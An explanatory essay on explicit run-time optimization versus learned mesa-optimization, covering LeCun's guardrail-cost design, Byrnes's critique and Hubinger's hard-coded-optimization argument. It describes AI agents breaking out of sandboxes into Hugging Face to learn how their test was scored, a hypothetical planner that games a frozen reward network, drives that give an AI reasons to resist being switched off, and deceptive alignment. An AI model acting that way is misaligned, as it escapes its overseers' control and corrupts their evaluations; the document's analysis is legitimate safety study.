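# Explicit test-time optimization of a fixed objective versus learned internal optimization

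## Two kinds of optimization at run time

Optimization means changing something step by step to improve a score. Modern AI systems get their abilities from optimization during training, when an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until the network makes few errors on example data. In many systems, optimization stops there. The trained network turns each input into an output through a set sequence of arithmetic, and nothing in its code compares candidate answers. Other systems continue to optimize in use. A chess program examines many continuations before each move, and a robot controller may revise a planned motion repeatedly before carrying it out. This is called test-time optimization, which means improving a candidate answer by repeated computation after training, separately for each input.

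Optimization at run time can arise in two ways. In explicit optimization, programmers write the procedure and the score as separate, identifiable parts of the code. In learned internal optimization, also called mesa-optimization, training produces optimization inside a network's own computation, toward a target that nobody wrote down. Some people hold that explicit optimizers are safe by construction, or at least safer than networks that may be optimizing undetected. What that claim means depends on what an explicit optimizer consists of.

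### Four parts and one small problem

Any run-time optimizer has four parts. The search variable is whatever the procedure may change: a plan, a program, a guess about a hidden cause. The objective is the function that scores candidates. The solver is the procedure that improves candidates under the objective, and the stopping rule determines when it quits and returns what it has. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the general problem as

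y*(x) ∈ argmin over y of f(y; x)

where f is the objective, y the search variable and x the input, which stays put while the solver works. Solver and stopping rule appear nowhere in this formula. It defines the right answer and leaves open how, or whether, a machine gets near it.

A problem small enough to do by hand has all four parts. Some hidden quantity z, say how far today's temperature departs from the seasonal average, has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 before anyone measures it. This is its prior, N(0,1). A cheap thermometer then reads x = 2, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. What is z? A natural score for guesses is

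E(z) = z²/2 + (2 − z)²/2

The first term grows as the guess moves away from the prior mean, and the second grows as it moves away from the reading. A score like this is called an energy, and it is low for candidates that fit the input and high for those that do not. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes most of machine learning in terms of energies. It turns an energy E(z) into probabilities by making p(z) proportional to e^(−E(z)), so each extra unit of energy makes a candidate about 2.7 times less probable.

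Multiplying out gives E(z) = (z − 1)² + 1. The best guess is therefore 1, halfway between the prior and the reading, and the exponential rule gives a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance ½. This is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of z given the reading. Real problems can rarely be solved by algebra like this, so they usually need a solver.

Gradient descent moves the guess downhill in proportion to the slope, here 2z − 2. With a starting guess of 0 and a step size of 0.25, the next guesses are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on toward 1, and each step halves the remaining distance. If the program stops once a step changes the guess by less than 0.01, it returns 0.992 after seven steps.

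Fixed-point iteration applies one function repeatedly until its output stops changing. The gradient step simplifies to z ← 0.5z + 0.5, and iterating that function produces the same numbers in the same order as gradient descent. But a programmer who saw only this line of code would see no sign of the energy, the prior or the thermometer.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a range of guesses instead of a single best one. It is a random walk that, in the long run, visits candidates in proportion to a specified probability. In the simplest version, the Metropolis rule, the algorithm proposes a random move, accepts it if the energy falls, and accepts it with probability e^(−Δ) if the energy rises by Δ. It therefore accepts a move from z = 1 (energy 1) to z = 2 (energy 2) with probability e^(−1), about 0.37, and always accepts the reverse move. Because the rule uses only energy differences,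 it avoids computing the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, which is usually infeasible for realistic models. Over a long run, the chain spends about 8% of its time above z = 2. These values have high energy, but the sampler should return them because its target is the whole posterior.

Variational inference turns the task back into optimization by changing the search variable. Instead of a number, the solver adjusts a distribution q, here a normal one with mean m and variance v. It does so to raise the evidence bound (or ELBO), a computable lower limit on the log-probability of the data:

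log p(x) ≥ [average of log p(x | z) under q] − KL(q ‖ prior)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from the prior. For the thermometer the right-hand side works out to

−½ log 2π − E(m) − v + ½ log v + ½

If q is the prior, the bound is −3.42. The bound is highest at m = 1 and v = ½, where it is −2.27. This maximum equals log p(x = 2) exactly, because the true posterior is also normal and q can match it. The bound includes the energy, and its ½ log v term keeps q from shrinking to a single point.

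### Which parts did a person write?

In the thermometer problem a person wrote all four parts. Working systems are more mixed, and the word "explicit" can hide the mixture.

The objective can be learned. In robot control it is often a learned estimate of how well an action will turn out, and a trained network can also serve as an energy. Once its weights are frozen, such an objective is fixed in the sense that it does not change while the system runs, even though no person wrote it. The search variable can be learned as well. Some of the methods that Amos reviews search a latent space, a set of internal codes produced by training, and translate the code they select into an answer only at the end. Partway through such a search, the candidate is a list of numbers whose meaning nobody chose.

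A solver can be partly or almost entirely learned. One method in Amos's tutorial keeps a standard solver for quadratic programs and trains a network to set only its step size. *Neural Ising Machines via Unrolling and Zeroth-Order Training* (2026) learns almost the whole solver. An Ising problem asks for the setting of many coupled two-way switches that has the lowest energy. The energy function is written explicitly and stays fixed, while training, rather than a human designer, shapes the rule for updating the switches. In a simplified network with one layer and ten inputs, training first arrived at greedy steepest descent, with every weight negative, which often got stuck in poor configurations. As training continued, some weights turned positive and the rule developed something like momentum, which helped the search escape those configurations.

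A stopping rule determines how hard a system optimizes its objective. The best examples come from looped transformers, language models that apply one block of layers repeatedly instead of using a stack of different layers. The simplest rule is a fixed number of loops for every input. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares this rule with a learned gate that predicts where to stop from the model's internal state. *LT2* (2026) describes a rule that is partly learned and partly written by hand. After each loop, a small trained layer outputs a probability that no further loops are necessary, and the looping ends when these probabilities add up to 0.99, a threshold people chose. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to shape the whole distribution over stopping times, rewarding depths at which the model's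 error is low.

Looped models also show that repetition is weak evidence of optimization. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that their internal states tend to approach fixed points over many loops. In experiments on Huginn, a word-piece counted as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per loop and stayed below that threshold, and different pieces of one text settled at quite different depths. In one sense, such a model must be minimizing something, because, as Amos points out, any fixed-point problem becomes an optimization problem if the objective is the squared gap between the function's output and its input. For the thermometer, that objective is (z − 1)²/4, which has its minimum at the right answer. For a language model, the objective is to change as little as possible on the next loop, and we can't tell from that what the resting state is good for.

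### Direct and amortized optimization

Solving similar problems from scratch each time repeats work. Amortized inference avoids this by training a network in advance to output, in one pass, the answer that a solver would compute for each input. In the thermometer example, the energy for a reading x is lowest at x/2, so the network only has to learn to halve its input. Amos compares the speed of the two approaches on a variational autoencoder, a model that describes each image by a distribution over hidden causes. On a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits, optimizing from scratch took 8 seconds to reach the quality that the network reached in 0.4 milliseconds.

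Amortization introduces some error. A network that learned to output 0.45x would answer 0.9 for the reading of 2, and (with v still at ½) the evidence bound would fall by 0.01. Researchers call this kind of shortfall the amortization gap. Amos also separates fully amortized models, which never evaluate the objective after training, from semi-amortized ones, which still do. A semi-amortized model might, for instance, learn a good starting guess and refine it with a few steps of gradient descent.

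The researcher Beren Millidge carried this distinction into AI safety with Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post for an AI safety company. Direct optimization, in Millidge's terms, computes a response on the fly for the situation at hand; the standard example is tree search in a board game. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from situations to solutions and then generalizes from it. With unlimited computing power the two would still end up in different places. The direct optimizer would find the optimal solution, and the amortized one would arrive at the best possible prediction of what solutions look like, given its training data. (Millidge regards amortized systems as probably the safer of the two, which is a separate claim.)

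Suppose a new thermometer is less accurate, with a noise variance of 3. Changing one number in the energy makes its second term (2 − z)²/6, and gradient descent now settles at 0.5, closer to the prior, as it should. The halving network still outputs 1 until it is retrained. Dai and Du describe the same difference in robotics, where a planner needs one more energy term to handle a new goal, whereas a trained policy, which maps situations directly to actions, must be retrained.

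Most strong planners combine the two kinds of optimization. AlphaGo, the Go program, ran a tree search, but learned networks suggested which moves to examine and estimated the value of positions, so the search did not have to play every line to the end. A mixture that arises without anyone designing it is more troubling. In a postscript to his post for Conjecture, Millidge writes that for some problems the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem, in which case amortized training could build a direct optimizer inside the network.

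### Optimization inside a network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the standard account of learned internal optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Learned internal optimization occurs when training produces a network that fits this description.

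The definition concerns internal structure and ignores behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so the optimizer is the person who designed the cap, not the cap itself. Without a restriction like this, the term would cover every network, because an observer can always write down a score that the network minimizes. Dai and Du, writing for a different purpose, show that whatever function f(x) a network computes, its output is the unique minimizer of the energy (y − f(x))²/2.

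Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is the one training uses to choose among networks. The mesa-objective is the one a network's internal search uses to choose among outputs, if it has such a search. The behavioral objective is the one an ideal observer would infer from the network's behavior. Training selects for networks whose outputs score well on the base objective, so the other two tend to agree with it on the training data. But once training ends, the base objective plays no part in the computation, so if the mesa-objective differs from it, the mesa-objective drives the behavior.

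In the thermometer problem, a network's outputs cannot show whether it is running an optimization. One network could start from z = 0 and have ten layers, each computing z ← 0.5z + 0.25x, the gradient step for a general reading x. Another could multiply x once, by the constant (1 − 2⁻¹⁰)/2. The first carries out ten steps of gradient descent and the second does a single multiplication, but they compute the same function, so both output about 0.999 for x = 2.

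It is harder still to identify the objective that the ten-layer network is descending. Its update is both a step of size 0.25 on the thermometer energy and a step of size 0.5 on the score (z − x/2)²/2, which contains neither a prior nor a noise term. Even recording all ten intermediate values would not distinguish the two. This is harmless for the original thermometer, because the two scores differ only by a factor and a constant. But if the network also receives the noise variance as an input, and that input always equals 1 in training, it may learn either the energy, including the noise term, or the score minimized at half the reading. Both fit the training data perfectly. At variance 3 and a reading of 2, the first gives an estimate of 0.5 and the second gives 1. A test would expose this difference only if it varied the noise variance.

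The same ambiguity turns up in real networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of networks, note that two models with identical input–output behavior may run radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Examining a network's internals may not resolve the ambiguity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two incompatible algorithms as explanations by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the neurons, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several different locations in the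 network. This network is far smaller than a language model, and stricter criteria might rule out some explanations, but the usual tests did not single out one algorithm even though the researchers had full access to a network small enough to check exhaustively.

Part of the difficulty is defining an optimizer. It is unclear whether the line z ← 0.5z + 0.5 explicitly represents an objective, since it more or less contains the slope of the energy but not the energy itself. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that no general and precise definition of an optimizer existed, which made it hard to judge whether any given network was one.

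### Three meanings of "safe by construction"

Much of the appeal of explicit optimization is that it removes this uncertainty. The solver and the objective are separate parts of the code, so nobody has to infer them from behavior. But "safe by construction" can refer to three different guarantees, and even in the thermometer problem, one can hold without the others.

"Explicit" can mean that people know the objective. E(z) fits on one line, so anyone can check what it rewards. A trained energy function with millions of weights is known only in a limited sense, because engineers can locate, copy and freeze it without knowing which strange candidates it would score well.

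Calling an objective explicit can mean that the system follows it. This fails if the step size is 1 instead of 0.25, because the gradient update becomes z ← 2 − z. The guess then alternates between 0 and 2 forever, and its energy never falls below its starting value. The energy function is correct and anyone can read it, but the output depends on whether the program stops after an odd or an even number of steps.

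It can also mean that following the objective does no harm. If the thermometer's noise variance is really 3 but nobody has updated the energy, the best estimate is 0.5. Gradient descent reaches 0.5 on its first step but continues to 0.75, 0.875 and finally 1, so its score improves while the estimate gets worse. This is called over-optimization, which means raising a score so far that the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Here the resulting error is half a degree, but when the search variable is a plan or a program, the damage depends on what that plan or program can do.

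A person who writes a system's objective needs little extra effort to know what it is, whereas people may not know the objective that a network has learned internally. The dispute over explicit test-time optimization is about whether a known, fixed objective also gives people reason to expect that the running system will follow it, and that nothing bad will happen when it does.

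## The view that a written objective with fixed limits makes a system safe

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the idea that a written objective can make an AI system safe. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs the AI company AMI Labs. He argues for a design he calls objective-driven AI, in which the system chooses every action by minimizing an objective that includes fixed safety terms. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a session at which he spoke, reports his view that such systems would be safe by construction.

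### How the system picks an action

*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a talk at Harvard, describes a design in which a perception module turns sensor data, possibly combined with memories, into an abstract description of the current state of the world, s₀. A world model W then predicts the next state from the current state and a candidate action. Before acting, the system can apply W repeatedly to predict the states s₁ to s_T that a sequence of actions would produce.

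Two kinds of cost score this predicted trajectory. The task cost C measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs G₁, G₂ and so on measure danger, and they apply to every state along the way, so a plan that ends well still scores badly if it does harm in the middle. A solver looks for the actions with the lowest total:

a* ∈ argmin over a₀, …, a_(T−1) of C(s_T) + Σₜ Σₖ wₖ Gₖ(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ)

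The weights wₖ determine how much each guardrail counts. The system searches over action sequences, and LeCun leaves open whether it does so by gradient descent, graph search, Monte Carlo tree search or another method. He points out that the scheme is identical to model predictive control, which engineers already use to run machinery.

Two refinements make the design more realistic. First, planning is hierarchical, with guardrails at each level. To get someone from an office in New York to Paris, the system first chooses flying, which gives the level below the subgoal of reaching the airport. Second, the world model has extra variables for whatever it can't predict, such as traffic. The planner can try many values of these variables and choose the plan with the best average result or the one with the least bad worst case.

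### Safe "by design, not by fine-tuning"

In his slogan, LeCun contrasts this with fine-tuning, which companies use to shape how language models behave. Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of good and bad answers, which changes its tendencies but gives it no separate rule for checking an answer before sending it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with Google's James Manyika, LeCun argues that developers can fine-tune for common questions but will always face a long tail of prompts that nobody trained for.

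The solver in an objective-driven system computes the guardrail costs for each plan it considers at run time, including in situations that no designer foresaw. The system can output only what the minimization returns, so a clever prompt cannot produce an action that skips the check. An engineer who thinks of a new danger can add a term to the objective without retraining the world model. Much of the appeal of this approach is that it doesn't require the system to have good intentions.

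Learning is also not supposed to alter the guardrails. LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, puts the system's basic drives in a module called the intrinsic cost. The paper requires this module to be "immutable and not subject to learning" so that the system cannot drift toward bad behavior (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). Training can change what the system predicts, but not how bad the module rates a given state.

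*A Path Towards* describes a planner that predicts states before acting. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a broadly sympathetic analysis, suggests that this would also help with supervision, because people could check the predictions for catastrophes before letting a plan go ahead. They would first have to work out what the world model's internal states mean, which the analysis describes as doable.

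LeCun's other argument against language models has held up less well. In the 2024 lecture, he supposed that each token (a word or piece of one) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. According to 金融界's Chinese news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), LeCun acknowledged at a discussion in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can now prove mathematical theorems. The case for run-time guardrails doesn't depend on the formula.

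The planning half of the design works on real robots, at least for simple tasks. V-JEPA 2 is a 2025 video model built on LeCun's approach. According to its paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, a version trained further on less than 62 hours of robot video controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its data. It picked up and placed objects by planning toward a picture of the goal. This tests the world model and the task cost, but not whether guardrail costs keep a far more capable planner safe.

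### LeCun on instincts and break-ins

LeCun has kept to this position as AI systems have changed. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea, which is to "hardwire the architecture" of an AI so that it can only pursue the goals people set for it, within guardrails. His examples, listed in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, included broad ones, such as submission to humans and empathy, and specific ones, such as not running people over and not swinging a robot arm near people while it holds a kitchen knife.

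By 2026 he was saying that any agent must foresee the consequences of its actions to be trustworthy. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble, an investor in AMI Labs, that this was "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable".

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Fortune in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that such incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained the agents, which he described as leaky and horribly designed. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". 金融界 reported that in Seoul on October 12 he again attributed such incidents to flawed safeguards, which he said better architecture and safety engineering could fix.

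He is right that the containment failed. But the evaluator METR, which investigated the break-in, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. If that counts as doing what they were asked, the request poorly expressed what OpenAI wanted, and a tighter sandbox would not have fixed the request. The incident does not test objective-driven AI, because these agents did not choose their actions by minimizing guardrail costs. To prevent the break-in with a guardrail, someone would have had to write a function that recognizes unauthorized access to another company's computers from a predicted state of the world.

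LeCun's remarks at the Seoul event also made the contrast with fine-tuning less clear. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In the 2024 lecture, he had said that such models could not be made non-toxic.

### Penalties and prohibitions

LeCun describes guardrails in two mathematically different ways. The LinkedIn post and the AMI Labs website describe systems that pursue tasks "subject to" guardrails, which suggests hard constraints that no plan may break. The lecture slides treat guardrails as costs that the system minimizes along with the task cost. This makes each guardrail a soft penalty, which a plan may incur if it reduces other costs enough.

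Suppose a person is standing in the way of LeCun's robot with the kitchen knife. The robot can finish in 60 seconds if it waits for the person to move, or in 10 if it reaches past them. The task cost is the time in seconds, and the guardrail adds a penalty of 40 if the blade comes too close to anyone. The total is 60 for waiting and 10 + 40 = 50 for reaching past, so the robot reaches past the person even though every part has worked as designed.

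Raising the penalty to 1,000 fixes this case, because the objective's value for reaching past rises to 1,010, but it may not fix a slightly different one. If the world model gives only a 1% chance that the blade will come too close, a planner that minimizes the objective's average value calculates 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 for reaching past, and the robot again reaches past instead of waiting. A planner that minimizes the worst-case value would still wait.

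With a hard constraint, the problem becomes

minimize C(s_T) subject to Gₖ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every k and t

and a plan that brings the blade too close is not a candidate, however much time it saves. LeCun could get the same result from his sum in some cases. If the task cost can never exceed 100 and any violation scores at least 1, a weight above 100 makes every violation worse than any safe plan, provided the planner considers the worst case.

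Hard constraints bring difficulties of their own. In a busy kitchen, perhaps no plan has exactly zero chance of hurting someone, so engineers must choose a probability they will tolerate, and they need a default action for when nothing qualifies. The constraint also applies to predicted states. If the world model wrongly predicts that the person will step back, reaching past satisfies the constraint on paper and the blade still comes too close. (A planner that searches hard through a learned world model tends to find such mistakes.)

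Constraints are most convincing when they cover everything anyone cares about. Logical Intelligence, a company whose technical research board LeCun chairs, has promoted its energy-based model Kona on roughly these grounds. The company says Kona suits work with little tolerance for error because it scores whole candidate solutions against constraints instead of composing an answer word by word. Its public demonstration at the January 2026 launch was Sudoku, where any full grid that breaks no rule is correct. Success at Sudoku is evidence that the solver works, but it is little help in judging how the same approach would perform with a power grid or a hospital, where writing down the rules is much of the problem.

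### The costs nobody knows how to write

Some of LeCun's guardrails are easy to write. The 2022 paper mentions excessive force, dangerous temperatures and low battery charge, all of which a robot can measure with sensors. "Don't run people over" is harder, because the cost function must recognize people, and in practice that takes a trained network. Freezing the network stops it from changing, but what it learned can still be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed. Empathy and submission to humans are harder still, because no instrument measures them.

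Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on this problem full time, thinks it undermines the whole claim to safety. The 2022 paper suggests that an AI could find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant, and Byrnes tries to turn that into something an engineer could build. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether anyone is praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

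Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip so that they praise it deliriously. The frozen network might well give this scene the highest score on every measure. Byrnes doesn't claim that the AI would necessarily do this, but he finds no strong reason in LeCun's paper to expect otherwise. He presents the frozen-network design as a guess at what LeCun had in mind. Freezing the network prevents it from being rewritten, but the planner can still search for situations that the network misjudges.

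Some of the proposed drives may work against human control. An AI that minimizes "hunger", meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. Byrnes argues that removing hunger from the list would not solve the problem, because almost any ambitious goal, including designing a better solar cell, gives a capable planner similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

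Even a rule that sounds simple can go wrong. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) compares penalizing an AI for lying with penalizing it for getting caught lying. Only the first seems like a good idea, but the two are the same in practice because the penalty applies only when something detects the lie. Objective-driven AI, which scores predicted states before acting, would still need some way to tell from a predicted state that a statement is a lie.

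The limits may also not be immutable. The 2022 paper includes a configurator, a trained module that adjusts the other modules for the task at hand and can also modulate the intrinsic cost. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* explains that LeCun suggests keeping this adjustment simple, perhaps only changing the relative weights of the built-in drives, but leaves open what the safety terms are and how the configurator learns to handle them. A trained network could therefore be setting the wₖ in the formula above. Designers could lock the weights on the guardrails, which may be what the 2024 slides mean by calling guardrail terms immutable.

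How much Byrnes's argument matters depends on the system. It hardly applies to a robot arm that must slow down near people, which needs a reliable person detector and a speed limit. AMI Labs is aiming at industrial control, among other uses, and many of the dangers there are unsafe pressures and temperatures. The argument is much stronger for an AI that can invent technology or manipulate people, because the list of things it must not do is long and mostly consists of concepts that nobody can yet define in code. Byrnes grants that building in a concern for people is possible in principle, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others at least some of the time.

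LeCun accepts that much of a system's safety depends on how its cost functions are written. According to The Decoder, he said in a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown that the morality of future machines would depend on how humans define their goals and guardrails. He generally tells people who want that settled first that engineers will work it out as they go. In a statement quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. He expects "a process of iterative refinement" in which mistakes may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aircraft have, but won't wipe out humanity.

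Byrnes rejects LeCun's comparison with jet engines. He likens the project to bioengineering a new intelligent species, and thinks all other work should stop until someone has established whether the species will care about people. They disagree partly about whether early failures will be small enough to learn from, which the design of the cost function can't settle. LeCun's comparison also supports a weaker claim than safety by construction. Jet engines became safe through decades of testing, accidents and redesign. If guardrails improve in the same way, a written objective makes that work easier but doesn't guarantee that the first system will be safe.

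## The view that a built-in solver removes the need for a hidden one

LeCun's claim is about the safety of the whole system, but a more modest argument for explicit optimization concerns the networks inside it. If a task rewards run-time optimization and the designers don't supply any, training may produce a hidden optimizer inside a network. A built-in solver might remove the advantage of learning a hidden one.

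Hubinger and colleagues make this suggestion in a short passage of their 2019 paper. In what they call hard-coded optimization, designers build in the search algorithm and the learned part of the system provides only the objective. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by sampling possible continuations. They argue that the more optimization the built-in algorithm does, the less the network has to do implicitly. They say only that this might help, and they don't claim that the learned objective would be a good one.

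### Why training might produce a solver

The suggestion rests on a simple model of where optimization is worth doing. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one policy from 1,024 takes ten bits. They assume that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply them by searching when it is given the task.

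Suppose there are N kinds of task and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits in total. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of run-time optimization uses up f(x) of them, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning. Tuning for one kind of task is no use for the others, so each kind gets only its share, (P − f(x))/N. The run-time search, by contrast, can work entirely on whatever task is at hand, so all x bits count every time. The optimization applied to each task is therefore

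(P − f(x))/N + x, with f(x) no greater than P

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x, so that each bit of run-time optimization uses up ten bits of training optimization. With N = 5, the total per task is 200 − 2x + x, or 200 − x. Run-time optimization lowers this total, so the best x is 0. With N = 100, the total is 10 − 0.1x + x, or 10 + 0.9x. The best x is then the largest that P allows, which is 100, and the network does all its optimization at run time. The switch comes at N = 10, where ten bits of training optimization provide one bit per task whether they go to tuning or to run-time optimization.

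The switch is this abrupt only because each bit uses the same amount of the budget. If each further bit uses more than the last, say f(x) = x²/10, the best x is 5N until the budget runs out. The network would already do 25 bits of its own optimization at N = 5, and 100 at N = 20.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Plants mostly follow simple policies that evolution tuned in advance, while animals with brains can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met. They also call the model a toy with questionable assumptions. An important one is that f(x) is roughly independent of N, on the grounds that an optimization algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs. But a practical search relies on rules of thumb about its subject, and training has to produce those too. If every kind of task needs its own rules, f(x) might be 2Nx. The total is then P/N − x, so run-time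 optimization always lowers it, however varied the tasks are. In this model, learned search helps only if much of the search machinery carries over from one task to another.

### Adding a built-in solver to the model

The 2019 paper leaves the built-in solver out of the formula, so the following extension is only an illustration. Suppose designers add a solver that supplies b bits of run-time optimization on every task, at no cost to the training budget. The total becomes

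(P − f(x))/N + x + b

Since b is a constant, it doesn't affect which x is best. With N = 100 and the original penalty of ten, the best x is still 100, however strong the built-in solver is. The built-in solver improves the system's performance, but a learned solver still adds exactly as much as it did before.

This changes if the task stops rewarding optimization at some point. Suppose 100 bits earn a perfect score and any more add nothing. Without a built-in solver, the network has to do all 100 bits of optimization at run time to reach that score. A built-in solver with b = 60 reduces the network's share to about 33 bits. With b = 90, tuning supplies the last ten and a learned solver adds nothing. Sudoku has a ceiling like this, but a system is unlikely to hit one soon in scientific research or making money.

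Adding b to x assumes that the two solvers contribute different things. If a learned search could only repeat the built-in solver's work, the total would be the tuning plus the larger of b and x. At N = 100, a network that learned no search would then get 10 + b bits, and one that put its whole budget into search would get 100. A built-in solver of more than 90 bits would therefore displace the learned one even on a task without a ceiling. The safety argument works only if there is either this kind of overlap or a ceiling. Overlap is far from guaranteed, because a tree search works better when the network guiding it can already look a few moves ahead. Researchers reported in 2024 that a chess network used with a built-in search had learned some look-ahead.

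### Dalrymple's argument from competition

In 2022 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, applied the same reasoning to engineers. If run-time optimization is so useful that training would produce it by accident, people competing to build good systems should be adding it deliberately. Dalrymple recalled that in 2019 some people had treated the apparent lack of systems with deliberate run-time optimization as evidence against the worry about learned optimizers. He searched the literature for such systems and found quite a few.

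Dalrymple concluded that a trend toward built-in optimizers supports the idea that optimization is competitive, and so makes it more plausible that general-purpose networks will learn it by accident as they grow. He also saw the trend as a partial remedy, because people can understand and control optimization better when they have engineered it. He thought that work on built-in solvers would probably speed up both safe and unsafe AI, with a somewhat larger effect on safe AI, but he wasn't confident enough to recommend it.

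Dalrymple's argument depends on the engineered solver not sacrificing performance. If it does, a learned optimizer could still improve performance. Even with this condition met, he didn't think built-in optimization could rule out the learned kind. He hoped to combine built-in optimization with other methods to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because it has learned that doing so serves some other goal.

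### Layers that solve a problem

Many of the systems Dalrymple found use differentiable solver layers. A solver layer gets its output by solving an optimization problem defined by numbers from the rest of the network. To train such a network, engineers need to know how the solution would change if those numbers were slightly different.

Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, built software that works this out for a large class of convex problems, in which any solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. A person writes the form of the problem,

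minimize f₀(z; θ) over z, subject to fᵢ(z; θ) ≤ 0 for every i

possibly with some linear equations as further constraints, and training adjusts the parameters θ.

In the thermometer problem, for example, suppose the noise variance v is unknown and has to be learned. The energy is z²/2 + (x − z)²/(2v), and the layer returns the z at which the slope, z − (x − z)/v, is zero. Starting from v = 1, it returns 1 for a reading of 2, but the right estimate according to the training data is 0.5. Differentiating the zero-slope condition shows that, near v = 1, the answer falls by about 0.5 per unit increase in v, so training raises v. One gradient step of size 1 on the squared error takes v to 1.5 and the answer to 0.8, and further steps bring v toward 3, where the answer is 0.5.

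Training changes the energy but not the solver. The software converts each problem into a standard form, and engineers can use any algorithm that solves that form because Agrawal and colleagues differentiate the solution rather than the steps that led to it. The learned part is a single labeled number, which is very different from a hidden optimizer.

Larger systems keep this division but put much more into the learned part. *Diff-Explainer* (Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues, 2021) uses a solver layer to answer multiple-choice science questions. For each question, the system retrieves facts that may be relevant and scores how well each one fits each candidate answer. The solver then looks for the combination of one answer and a fixed number of facts with the highest total score, under constraints that people wrote. Earlier systems used integer programming, which makes all-or-nothing choices,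 so training could not trace errors in the final answer back through the solver to the scores. One of them could tune only nine parameters. Thayaparan and colleagues replaced these choices with values between 0 and 1, which let them train the solver layer together with the Transformer that compares the sentences. They report improvements of 8.91% to 13.3% over the older solvers.

That is decent evidence that solvers and learning work well together. But the experiments measured the quality of answers and explanations, not whether the Transformer did less optimization of its own, so they provide little evidence about whether a built-in solver replaces a hidden one.

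Dalrymple's condition about performance is also hard to meet on big problems. *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021) proposes a faster method for one class of problems, and reports that the developers of OptNet, an early solver layer, acknowledged it may be impractical with a moderate to large number of variables. *BPQP* (2024) still gave poor scaling as the reason for developing a new method. Convexity is a further limit. It suits power grids and the heating of buildings, two of the applications on Dalrymple's list, but most of what people want from a general-purpose AI isn't a convex problem. If a solver handles one convex piece of a task, the rest of the task still rewards whatever the network can learn.

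### What designers gain if the objective is still learned

When the 2019 paper appeared as a series of forum posts, a reader asked how a built-in solver helps if the danger comes from a bad objective and the network still learns its objective when optimization is hard-coded. The first answer was that a built-in solver might keep hidden optimizers from arising at all, and that this was the passage's only claim.

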